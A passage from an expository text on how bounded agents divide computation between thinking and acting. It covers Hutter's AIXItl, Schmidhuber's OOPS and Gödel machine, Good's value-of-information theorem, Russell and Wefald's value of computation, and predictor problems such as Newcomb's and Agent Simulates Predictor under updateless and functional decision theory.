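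The preparation takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps and uses no input. Each cycle then takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. If policies have up to 30 bits and run for up to a million steps each, a cycle takes at most about 10^15 steps. If all these policies passed the proof stage, about a billionth of those steps would go to the policy whose action the agent takes. With proofs of 100 bits, the preparation takes about 10^34 steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* predicts that the proofs will be much longer than the policies, so the preparation would take more steps than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime.

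In return, AIXItl's estimate in every cycle is at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. This resembles asymptotic bounded optimality, except that here the machine must be 2^l times as fast. The guarantee also covers only proved estimates, so a policy that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate in time loses to a worse one that can. The agent may also change policies from one cycle to the next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually very hard even for a better player.

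### Reusing earlier solutions

Neither Levin search nor Hutter's algorithm uses what it found on earlier problems to solve a new one. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, or OOPS, is a form of Levin search for a series of tasks. On each new task, it spends half its time testing programs that begin with the last successful program and the other half testing programs with new beginnings, which may still call or copy earlier solutions.

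The two halves test programs differently. An extension of the last program only has to solve the new task, because the old part finishes the earlier tasks without reading the added instructions. A program with a new beginning must solve every task so far. OOPS therefore searches for a single program that solves the whole series, and it starts afresh when that is quicker than extending the old program.

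Schmidhuber gives the total slowdown as a factor of 8, compared with a search that allots each program time in exact proportion to its probability. The split accounts for a factor of 2 and the doubling rounds for a factor of 4, as in Chedid's version of Levin search. The total matches 4/(1 − s) for s = 50%. If the earlier solutions are useless, the agent has lost only the factor of 2 from the split.

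Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. On a personal computer, OOPS could not get beyond 3 disks within a week. Schmidhuber then tried giving it 30 easier tasks before the Hanoi ones, in which it had to write n ones followed by n twos.

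On the first five of these tasks, OOPS kept extending its program, which became long and clumsy. On the sixth, after about 0.3 days in total, it found a short new program that calls itself and works for every n. This program solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds.

OOPS then moved on to the Towers of Hanoi and solved the problem for one disk almost at once. Two disks took more than a day. After about three days it found a ten-instruction program that solved the problem for three disks and also worked for any other number. The whole series of 60 tasks took four days and about 679 billion steps. OOPS had used 541 billion of these, about 80%, by the time it found the general Hanoi program. Running that program on 30 disks took 33 billion steps, or 5% of the total.

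The first three instructions of the Hanoi program change the search by raising the probability of the instructions OOPS had used in its program for ones and twos, several of which the Hanoi program also needs. This increased the probability of finding the Hanoi program from 4.5 × 10^−14 to 9.3 × 10^−11, which is equivalent to shortening the program by 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that the change made the search about 1,000 times faster and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

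The experiment is good evidence that experience can greatly reduce the constant in Levin search, but Schmidhuber gave the system a lot of help. He chose the practice tasks, supplied instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and raised the probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful. As solutions accumulate, it also becomes harder for later programs to find and reuse the right parts of them.

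### A machine that can change its own split

In all the systems so far, the designer fixes the shares. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* starts with a policy for acting and a program that searches for proofs, and may replace either. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software, its goal and what it knows about the environment. The machine switches to a new program when the proof search finds one, along with a proof that switching to it at a certain moment has higher expected utility than carrying on as before.

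Schmidhuber lists changing the split between proof search and acting among the simplest improvements the machine could make. As an invented example, suppose the machine spends half its steps on each, and its axioms imply that no policy can earn over 10% more reward than the current one. If it stops searching, it earns the current policy's full rate. If it keeps the equal split, it earns at most 0.5 × 1.1 = 55% of that rate, because the steps spent searching earn nothing. The machine doesn't have to calculate either value exactly. It only has to prove that stopping is better.

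A shorter paper, also called *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber), proves that every such switch is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. The alternative to switching now is to keep searching, which includes the option of switching later to any better program the search finds. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also shows that waiting for a better program is not worthwhile.

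This is a strong result about the moment of switching, but it doesn't limit how long the machine takes to reach that moment. Until the machine finds its first proof, it keeps the split its designer chose. Schmidhuber's initial proof search is a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs. If such a program has 20 instructions drawn from a set of 64, its probability is 2^−120, and the search may need about 10^36 times as many steps as the program itself. The machine can avoid Hutter's requirement that a program be right on every input, and it can speed up its own proof search once it has proved that a change is worthwhile, but it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove with the time and memory it has.

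Schmidhuber expects small changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites. In one of his examples, an agent that wants to avoid hunger has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove quickly that it should leave now and settle the details on the way.

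## Looking at the input first and deciding how long to think

An agent that waits for its input can ignore all other possible inputs, unlike Hutter's proof search. If each number in the prime-number problem takes 1,000 steps to judge, judging all of them beforehand takes about 10^15 steps. Waiting also lets the agent use more steps on harder inputs. An even number needs only one division, while trial division on 999,999,999,989 needs about a million.

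### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as long as the agent's choice does not influence what it learns. Suppose the input is A or B with equal probability, and the agent must say which. A right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one has a utility of 0. If the agent doesn't look at the input, either answer has an expected utility of 0.5. If it looks first, it always answers correctly and gets 1.

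For the general case, let f(x, y) be the payoff of action y on input x, and let E be the average over inputs, weighted by the prior. The theorem rests on the inequality

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)]

The left side is the value of choosing one action without looking at the input, and the right side is the value of looking and then choosing. To prove the inequality, take any action y. On every input, the best action for that input has at least as high a payoff as y, so an agent that looks first gets at least as much on average as one that always chooses y. This holds for every y, including the one with the highest average payoff. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best on every input that might arrive. If the agent is still unsure of the payoffs after seeing x, f(x, y) stands for the expected payoff given x, and the proof is the same.

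Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to letting each American state adopt whichever tax regime gives its own residents the highest total income. The national total is then at least as high as it would be under any single national regime. The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage and the philosopher Frank Ramsey also had versions of the theorem.

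Looking must not change what the agent looks at. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also know that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem can fail if someone has predicted the agent's choice.

Good's theorem supports using the input more strongly than it supports delaying computation until the input arrives, because a policy chosen beforehand can also use the input. In the example with A and B, the agent can adopt the policy "say A on A and B on B" in advance and still earn 1. Ahmed and Salow defend the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The agent then chooses among all functions from answers to actions. It need not learn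 the answer itself, since it could program a computer to place the right bet. Any argument for waiting must therefore rest on the amount of computation required, which Good's theorem leaves out.

Thinking can reduce an agent's logical uncertainty even when it has nothing left to observe. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends from looking to thinking if the agent's present probability for each claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. In the prime-number problem, for example, an agent that gives its number a 16% chance of being prime should also give a 16% chance that a full test will find it prime. Ulysses did not meet this condition. He believed that the rocks were dangerous and that the sirens' song would make him think them safe, so he had good reason not to listen freely. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*,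 likewise treats reasoning as a way of gathering evidence, open to any agent unsure of logical facts.

### When to stop

An agent that always accepted free information might never act. Skyrms imagines a situation in which more free information is always available and the decision can always wait. Under Good's theorem, it is better at each moment to learn a little more before acting, so the agent never collects a payoff. The theorem compares acting now with acting after learning something, but this agent never acts.

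Thinking takes time, and acting later is usually worse. To balance better decisions against delay, the agent needs a method of thinking that it can interrupt. An *anytime algorithm* can give an answer whenever the agent stops it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, add that the agent should be able to suspend and resume it with almost no overhead. One anytime algorithm starts with any route through a list of cities, tries random changes, and keeps those that shorten the route.

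The stopping rule is to continue while the expected gain from the next computation exceeds the penalty for the delay. In the example from *Computational Limits*, the gain falls below the penalty after about 2.5 units of time. The rule is harder for an actual agent to follow. Solutions typically improve in jumps, so a stretch without progress doesn't prove that the agent should stop. The penalty also rarely grows linearly with time, and it may depend on a deadline that the agent doesn't know.

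An agent that spends longer thinking about one question also gives up time to think about others. Pettigrew adapts an example from Jane Friedman, in which a glazier counts the windows of the Chrysler Building to bid for a contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs north-east to south-west. She knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she could work out the direction of Park Avenue too, but she would lose count, so she should keep counting. If she instead overhears someone describe what may be the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop counting and think about those.

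Schut and Wooldridge describe Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean's method for dividing thinking time between several problems. It needs a *performance profile* for each algorithm, a curve of the expected quality of its answer against its running time. Suppose an agent must respond to one event at noon and another at one o'clock. The hour between them goes entirely to the later event, because the earlier one has passed. The method then assigns the time before noon slice by slice, always to the algorithm whose profile is rising faster. If the profiles show diminishing returns and the agent knows when the events will happen, no other schedule does better. But the agent gets its profiles from statistics on earlier runs, so it does part of the work before seeing the input.

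### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the stopping rule into a more general form. At any moment the agent has a default action α, the one it would take if it stopped now. It can take α, or it can perform some computation S that might change its mind. Let u_i be the utility that the agent will estimate for action i after S, and let TC(|S|) be the cost of a delay as long as S. In Schut and Wooldridge's account, the expected value of computation is then

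E[V(S)] = E[max over i of u_i] − E[u_α] − TC(|S|)

The first two terms give the benefit of S, which is the expected improvement from being able to switch to a better action. Their sum is never negative, for the same reason that Good's theorem holds. A computation that could not change the agent's action has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. The ideal agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected value until none has a positive value, and then takes its default action.

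Suppose that in the prime-number problem a full test of a number costs $100 and dividing by a few small numbers is free. Before the agent sees its number, its default answer is "not prime". A test would change that answer only for the 3.7% of numbers that are prime, each time turning a $1,000 loss into a win and gaining $2,000. The average benefit is about $75, which is less than the test costs. If the agent then looks at its number and finds that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, the chance that it is prime rises to about 16%. The benefit of the test rises to about $328, and its net value to $228. If the number is instead even and larger than 2, the test is worthless because the number cannot be prime.

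An agent can hardly calculate the exact value of a computation, because that depends on everything it might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald therefore had the agent consider one step at a time and judge each as if it were the last before acting. This *single-step assumption* can go badly wrong. Suppose the agent must pay a small amount for each further division of the number that survived division by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Dividing by 11 can't change its answer from "not prime", because even if 11 doesn't divide the number, the chance that it is prime only rises from 16% to 18%. No single division can change the answer until the agent has tried every prime up to about 1,800, so it stops at once, although a full test has a benefit of $328.

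If the agent's estimates are accurate, the rule can make it stop too soon but not too late. The agent could always stop after the next step, so the true value of that step is at least as high as its single-step value. A designer can reduce the problem by treating a series of divisions as one computation, but then has to decide how long each series should be.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, conceded that the assumption is "untenable in general" but used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one based on alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, and Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer positions. This is good evidence that a crude estimate of the value of thinking can be useful,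 at least in a game where single steps of search often matter.

Choosing what to compute and choosing when to stop are separate parts of the method, and the win at Othello doesn't show how much each contributed. *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (Farquhar, 2004) compared the parts on sliding-tile puzzles and on routes through grids. The largest gains came from better ways of turning search results into a decision. Better stopping rules and better choices of where to search helped less.

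### Slowing down to think

So far the agent has had to accept whatever it loses by delaying. An agent that plans while it moves can sometimes choose how much time it will have. In *Planning Time to Think*, Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017) give the example of a driver who slows down on the highway to study a map before an important exit. Most planners would never do this, because if a fast and a slow action lead to the same place, they discard the slow one.

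Cserna and colleagues built a planner, Slo'RTS, that takes the extra thinking time into account and can gain that time while moving. An earlier planner, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, could decide during its search whether to act or keep searching, but it could gain time only by taking an action that left the world unchanged, such as standing still.

In an invented example, an agent will choose between two routes after its next move. One takes 10 minutes. The other takes either 5 or 17, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by further planning. Without planning, it will take the first route, because the second averages 11 minutes. If it plans during the move, it will need 5 minutes half the time and 10 otherwise, or 7.5 on average. A slower move that leaves time to plan is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 2.5 minutes longer than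 a fast move that doesn't. Slo'RTS makes the same comparison using bell-shaped probability curves for the length of each route. The longer a move takes, the more the estimates are expected to change before the agent has to choose.

Cserna and colleagues first tested this decision rule on three artificial cases. Slo'RTS chose the fast action when there was little uncertainty about either route, and also when the routes were uncertain but so similar that the choice hardly mattered. It chose the slow action when one route was fairly certain and the other might turn out much better.

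They then compared it with a standard planner, LSS-LRTA*, on grids. On one grid, the best path led through a field of obstacles that looked slightly worse from outside than the way around. LSS-LRTA* went around, while Slo'RTS slowed down before the turn, searched further ahead and found the path through the field. Other grids imitated a highway, with a series of exits and no way to turn back. Slo'RTS reached the goal sooner on these as well, even though it moved more slowly.

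These results show that slowing down to think can help, but they do not show how often. The grids contained irreversible choices, where slowing down is useful, and Cserna and colleagues do not expect a benefit in every domain. They measured time by counting search steps, which leaves out the time Slo'RTS spends calculating whether to slow down. They argue that this overhead is small because it grows only in proportion to the number of available actions. Slo'RTS also limits the overhead by looking only one decision ahead and comparing only the two best options there.

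### Deciding how to decide

An agent that decides how long to think must do some thinking to make that decision. If that thinking also uses computation, the agent should decide how much of it to do, and so on without end. Savage suspected in 1954 that any attempt to treat calculation as an act to decide on would lead to a "fruitless and endless regression". He returned to the problem in 1967 with the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, still counts the regress among the paradoxes of the subject.

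Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent choosing between $100 and a sum that depends on a calculation, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could take the $100, take the uncertain sum without calculating, or try to work out the answer on a calculator. But it may not know whether its calculator can handle the problem. It could buy a book of algorithms to help it choose a method, but it may not know whether the book is worth buying. Each way of resolving an uncertainty adds another option with uncertainties of its own.

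Lipman proves that this process has an end. If one keeps adding options, if necessary beyond every finite stage, one reaches a set that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. The agent then chooses the option that looks best to it. An economist can therefore consistently describe an agent with limited rationality as choosing the best way to decide. But the proof doesn't help the agent divide its budget. Lipman says explicitly that the economist, not the agent, goes through the sequence, so the proof gives the agent no procedure to follow and no limit on how much computation such a procedure would need.

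A more practical reply is to stop after a level or two. In Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?*, P is the original problem, F(P) is the problem of how much effort to spend on P, and F(F(P)) is the problem of how much effort to spend on F(P). Conlisk recommends that economists study the first two and ignore the rest. He admits that this is a compromise, because F(P) is often more complicated than P, and an agent that cannot solve P perfectly has no obvious way to solve F(P) perfectly. He quotes the economist Leif Johansen's remark that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

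An agent can decide how long to think using a rule that takes little computation. Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* reports that the game-playing program AlphaZero originally spent one twentieth of its remaining time on each move, which takes one division to calculate. Under this rule, the program uses about half its time on the first 14 moves, whether they are hard or easy.

Rules that take little computation are a better answer to the regress than they may seem, because small errors about how long to think often do little harm. In the example with 100 steps, an agent that guessed and missed the best division by 10 steps still did better than one that used 10 steps on metareasoning. But this depends on the curve being flat near its top, and with a hard deadline, a small error can make the agent fail completely.

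The other reply is to learn in advance how long to think. Conlisk notes that an agent might gradually learn the right amount of effort from experience, but only if it faces a long series of problems that all require the same amount of thought and stay hard enough to need it. He considers these conditions delicate.

Recent systems relax the last condition by learning a rule that responds to the problem. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a method that learns to select computations. It came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem: deciding when to stop thinking, dividing thought between options, and planning. In a simulated emergency, it remained useful even after they counted the time it spent selecting computations.

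Wang started from Thinker, a program that searches a fixed number of steps before each move, and let it stop searching at any point. During training, the program lost a small amount of reward for each search step, so it could learn when further search was worth the lost reward. The task was to pack a knapsack with the most valuable selection from nine items within a weight limit. A perfect packing earned 1, plus a bonus in some versions. The scores below include the penalty for searching, with the average number of search steps per move in brackets.

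| Task | Penalty per step | Learned stopping | Best fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.001 | 0.954 (3.4) | 0.932 (9) |
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 (3.0) | 0.900 (9) |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 (6.9) | 1.839 (13) |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 (3.8) | 1.600 (9) |
| Bonus of 2 | None | 2.672 (19.8) | 2.767 (19) |

Learned stopping did better at moderate penalties, usually with much less search, but far worse with the bonus of 1 and the highest penalty. The last row also shows a failure of learning, because the program could have matched the alternative by searching for exactly 19 steps every time. Learning when to stop is therefore itself a hard problem, even with nine items and 6.4 million moves of training. Wang excludes the computation used for this training from the comparison, just as Russell and Subramanian exclude the designer's search from the definition of bounded optimality.

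A learned stopping rule is itself a policy. It determines whether to think further or act for every input and every state of the search, and the agent or its designer selects it before the input arrives. Skyrms reaches much the same view from Good's theorem. He argues that one must evaluate whole strategies for deliberating, because an agent that justifies its thinking one step at a time may never act.

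In the prime-number problem with the $100 test, always paying for the test earns $900 on average, and always answering "not prime" without it earns $925. The rule "divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and pay for the test only if none of them divides the number evenly" earns about $977. The agent applies this rule after seeing its number, but it can work out that the rule is good before seeing any number.

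## Settling the policy before thinking further

Good's theorem can fail when somebody has predicted what the agent will do. The agent can then lose money by looking, or even by thinking, before it chooses. Some decision theorists conclude that the agent should settle its policy first and do the rest of its thinking later.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

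| | She predicted "only the opaque box" | She predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has tested 200 people and been wrong about only one. The 100 people who left the extra $1,000 behind therefore received at least $99 million in total, while the 100 who took it received at most $1.1 million.

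Two theories of choice give different answers. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by the results to expect given that the agent takes it, so the action counts as evidence about the prediction. Even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The money is already in place, so if the agent gives probability p to the million being there, taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

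### A free look that loses money

In Skyrms's version of the problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look. Once the agent knew what was in the box, taking both would be worth $1,000 more whatever it had seen. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the agent will take both boxes, and so that the opaque one is empty.

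Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes only the opaque box, without looking, gets $990,000 on average. By Good's reasoning, looking should be worth $1,000 more, because the agent would find the million 99% of the time and could take both boxes whatever it saw. But an agent that looks and then takes both will find the million only 1% of the time, so it gets $11,000 on average.

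Good's inequality fails here because it uses the same probabilities on both sides. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz shows that for the inequality to hold in evidential decision theory, each possible finding must be equally probable whether the agent looks first or acts without looking. In the example, the probability of finding the million falls from 99% if the agent acts without looking to 1% if it looks. Looking is evidence about what the predictor put in the box, but it doesn't change the contents in the way that lighting Costello's match changed the match. Pruss (2026) extends Good's theorem only on the assumption that the case is not like Newcomb's.

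Looking harms the agent only if it will choose again afterwards. If it looks but takes only the opaque box whatever it sees, and the predictor predicts this just as reliably, it still gets $990,000 on average. So the case doesn't refute the principle Ahmed and Salow defend, of making one's action depend on the answer to a question, because they count doing the same thing whatever the answer as one way of depending on it.

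An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it has no reason to refuse to look. But it too can prefer to avoid free information. In another of Schwarz's examples, a predictor has guessed whether the agent will look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in a black box, and if not, she put $2 in a white box. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely and may take only one box. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that she expected it to look and take the black box, which it values at only 50 cents before looking.

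### Agent Simulates Predictor

In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can lose the million just by thinking. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can run her whole procedure. She cannot run the agent's program in full, so she reasons about it in general terms from what she knows of its decision theory and computing power.

Suppose the agent begins by computing the prediction. Whatever the result, it then treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both, because doing so is worth $1,000 more. Although the predictor cannot follow every step of this calculation, she knows that an agent of this kind will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

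Suppose instead that the agent first settles on taking only the opaque box, using an argument short enough for the predictor to follow. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent can still compute the prediction afterwards, as long as it doesn't reconsider its choice.

The calculation is like the free look, and it violates the same assumption of Good's theorem, because what the agent would discover by thinking depends on whether it is the kind of agent that thinks before choosing. It can be nearly certain that the prediction is "only the opaque box" if it settles its choice first, and "both boxes" if it computes the prediction first.

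Wei Dai gave a numerical example of this problem in a 2010 message, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts "only the opaque box" if the simulation gives that answer within those steps. The agent itself has 10^200 steps and no penalty for using them. It gets the million if it decides on the opaque box within the first 10^100 steps, but nothing if it reaches the same decision one step later. The agent should therefore decide before using more than a tiny fraction of its budget.

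Dai showed with a second example that being easy to predict is not always an advantage. The agent may take one of a million boxes. The predictor has used 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts she could find, to work out which box it will take, and has put $1 million in every other box. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps. She will probably have predicted the first box that occurs to it, so it should use its extra steps to choose in a way she could not have predicted. A box picked at random would be empty only one time in a million. Dai concluded that the outcome can depend on how an agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself.

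### Updateless decision theory

Dai had published a decision theory for problems with predictors the year before, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned some piece of information.

Dai represents the agent as a program S that receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. He represents the world as another program, which runs S at one or more points. If a predictor simulates the agent, the world program runs S once for the prediction and again for the real choice. For each possible Y, S evaluates what would happen throughout the world program if it returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. If it is uncertain which program describes the world, S considers several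 and weights them by how much the agent cares about each.

S uses its input to tell which of its outputs it is choosing, but not to rule out possible worlds. Dai illustrates this with *counterfactual mugging*. An agent with $100 faces a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updates on it will refuse, because paying would only lose it $100. S counts both outcomes of the toss. If it pays on heads, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, whereas if it refuses, it always ends with $100.

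An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, S must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The rule with the best average score gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls among those left, as an updating agent would.

### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai found a flaw in this version of the theory within a few months. In Dai's example, a predictor makes two copies of an agent, gives one the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

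When copy 1 considers answering A, it needs to know what the same program would answer on input 2. If it assumes that the other copy would give the same answer it does, both A and B look worthless. If it assumes that the other copy would give the opposite answer, both look equally good, so it may as well say A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also say A, and then neither gets anything, because each copy chooses only its own output while the payoff depends on both.

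In UDT1.1, the 2010 revision of the theory, the agent sets its input aside and compares every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, of which there are four here.

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best, and the agent takes the one that comes first in its list. Both copies run the same program, so they pick the same mapping. Each copy then looks up its own number in that mapping, and one says A and the other B. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a similar example in which the choices must match. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and may take $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. Under the original theory, it may take $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the other result, whereas under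 UDT1.1 it always takes $20.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For each mapping f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements f. The agent then finds the mapping f* with the highest value. When it receives its input X, it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

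UDT1.1 thus uses nearly the whole budget to search for a policy, which it then executes with a single lookup. With two actions, every additional input doubles the number of mappings to search, and the prime-number problem has 3^(2^40) of them, a number with over 500 billion digits. For each mapping, the agent would also have to work out the probabilities of the outcomes that could follow from implementing it. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities, and described the search as exhaustive only for simplicity.

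More computing power would not remove every difficulty, because UDT1.1 stops the agent from using its input too early but not from using its own calculations too early. Dai called the result "unintentional simulation". For example, two agents that follow the theory play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, one with 10^100 steps of computation and the other with vastly more. While the faster agent works out the consequences of cooperating or defecting, it is likely to simulate the slower one and learn its move. It then treats that move as fixed and defects, just as the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor takes both boxes.

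In 2011 Dai proposed a further version, UDT2, in which the agent also chooses how long to think. It pauses its reasoning at regular intervals and asks which program it would be best to turn into. One option is to keep reasoning and ask again later. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents could turn into a program that simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both adopt this program before a certain time. The faster agent would then gain nothing by finding out early what the slower one does, because it would have to adopt the program too or face defection.

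UDT2 treats the time spent on a decision as part of the decision, as Agent Simulates Predictor requires. But Dai did not work it out precisely, and he later wrote that he was not very happy with it. UDT2 also relies on the agent having good enough beliefs at each interruption to recognize that stopping is worthwhile before it computes the result that would spoil the choice.

### Policy selection against a blackmailer

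In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a more general argument for choosing policies, which they call *policy selection*. They imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has obtained its program and can predict it perfectly. He has a computer virus that would cost them both at least $150 million. Once he has released it, the agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is sure the agent will pay.

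An agent that chooses after the release pays, because it loses less that way. The researcher can predict this and releases the virus. An agent that compares policies adopts "refuse if he releases it", because this policy leads to no release and no loss, and it would refuse even if the virus were already out. Refusing can still be the better policy when the researcher predicts imperfectly. If he always blackmails an agent that would pay, and mistakenly releases the virus with probability ε when the agent would refuse, then refusing loses $150 million × ε on average. This is less than the $100 million lost by paying when ε is below two thirds.

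Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection can never do worse than choosing an action after an observation. An agent that selects policies can always pick the one that takes whichever action would look best after each observation, but an agent that chooses afterwards cannot always follow the best policy. This is correct if comparing policies takes no computation. A bounded agent may run out of steps before it finds even a fairly good policy, and could have done better by thinking about its actual input.

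Soares and Fallenstein offer their formal version of UDT as a definition of the best policy, not as something a machine could run. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each policy, looks for a proof that choosing it would lead to that outcome. To know when to give up on a proof, the agent would need a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can determine whether any given search will ever end.

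### Functional decision theory as program search

*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. Beren Millidge (2026) finds the usual definitions opaque and replaces them with a search over programs. The environment is a program that takes a policy, runs it wherever the situation calls for it, and returns a utility. The agent should choose

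Policy* = argmax over policies of Env(Policy)

In Newcomb's problem, the environment runs the policy twice, once to obtain the prediction and fill the opaque box, and again to obtain the agent's choice. Both runs give the same answer, so the policy of taking only the opaque box returns $1,000,000 and that of taking both boxes returns $1,000. No policy returns $1,001,000. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the environment again runs one policy twice, and cooperating returns more than defecting.

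To represent causal decision theory, Millidge adds a line to the program that overwrites the agent's choice after the second run. The predictor has no access to this line, so the agent can have her predict "only the opaque box" and still take both. In Millidge's terms, causal decision theory lets the agent intervene at *run time*, when the computer executes the program, while functional decision theory lets it choose only its policy, at *compile time*, when programmers prepare the program. If a cosmic ray that the predictor could not have foreseen struck the agent's hardware at the last moment and made it take both boxes, the agent would get $1,001,000. Millidge accepts that causal decision theory is correct in a world where agents can make choices like this.

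The programs show clearly why one policy affects both the prediction and the choice. They are less useful for deciding how to divide a budget, because Millidge explicitly sets aside the practical problem of searching a possibly infinite set of policies, and the agent in the examples compares only two. An agent that does its own searching has no separate compile time. Its search is part of the program it is running, so the predictor has to foresee the result of that search. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can't run the agent's program, so the payoff depends on whether the search is simple enough for her to follow, as well as on the policy it finds.

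Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the stronger predictor loses. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human plays against an agent he has heard is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. Millidge answers that the agent loses because the human knows its policy, not because it predicts well, and that the agent should consider a wider range of policies, including random ones. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever it foresaw, he would do best to write 5 as well. But the agent would have to settle on this policy without first computing what he would write.

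### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists accept that people who take only the opaque box usually leave richer, but deny that this makes their choice rational. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. People the predictor expected to take one box can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while people she expected to take both can choose between nothing and $1,000. Everyone gets $1,000 more by taking both, and the large difference in wealth comes from what she had already put in the opaque box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz likewise holds that taking both boxes is rational, even when both are transparent and almost everyone who takes only one gets $1,000,000.

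The same reply applies to Agent Simulates Predictor. By computing the prediction, the agent learns that the opaque box is empty, but the computation doesn't cause it to be empty. If the agent then left the $1,000 behind, it would get nothing. It may well wish it had been predictable, so that the predictor would have expected something else. That wish is a reason for the agent to bind itself before the prediction, but not to choose differently afterward.

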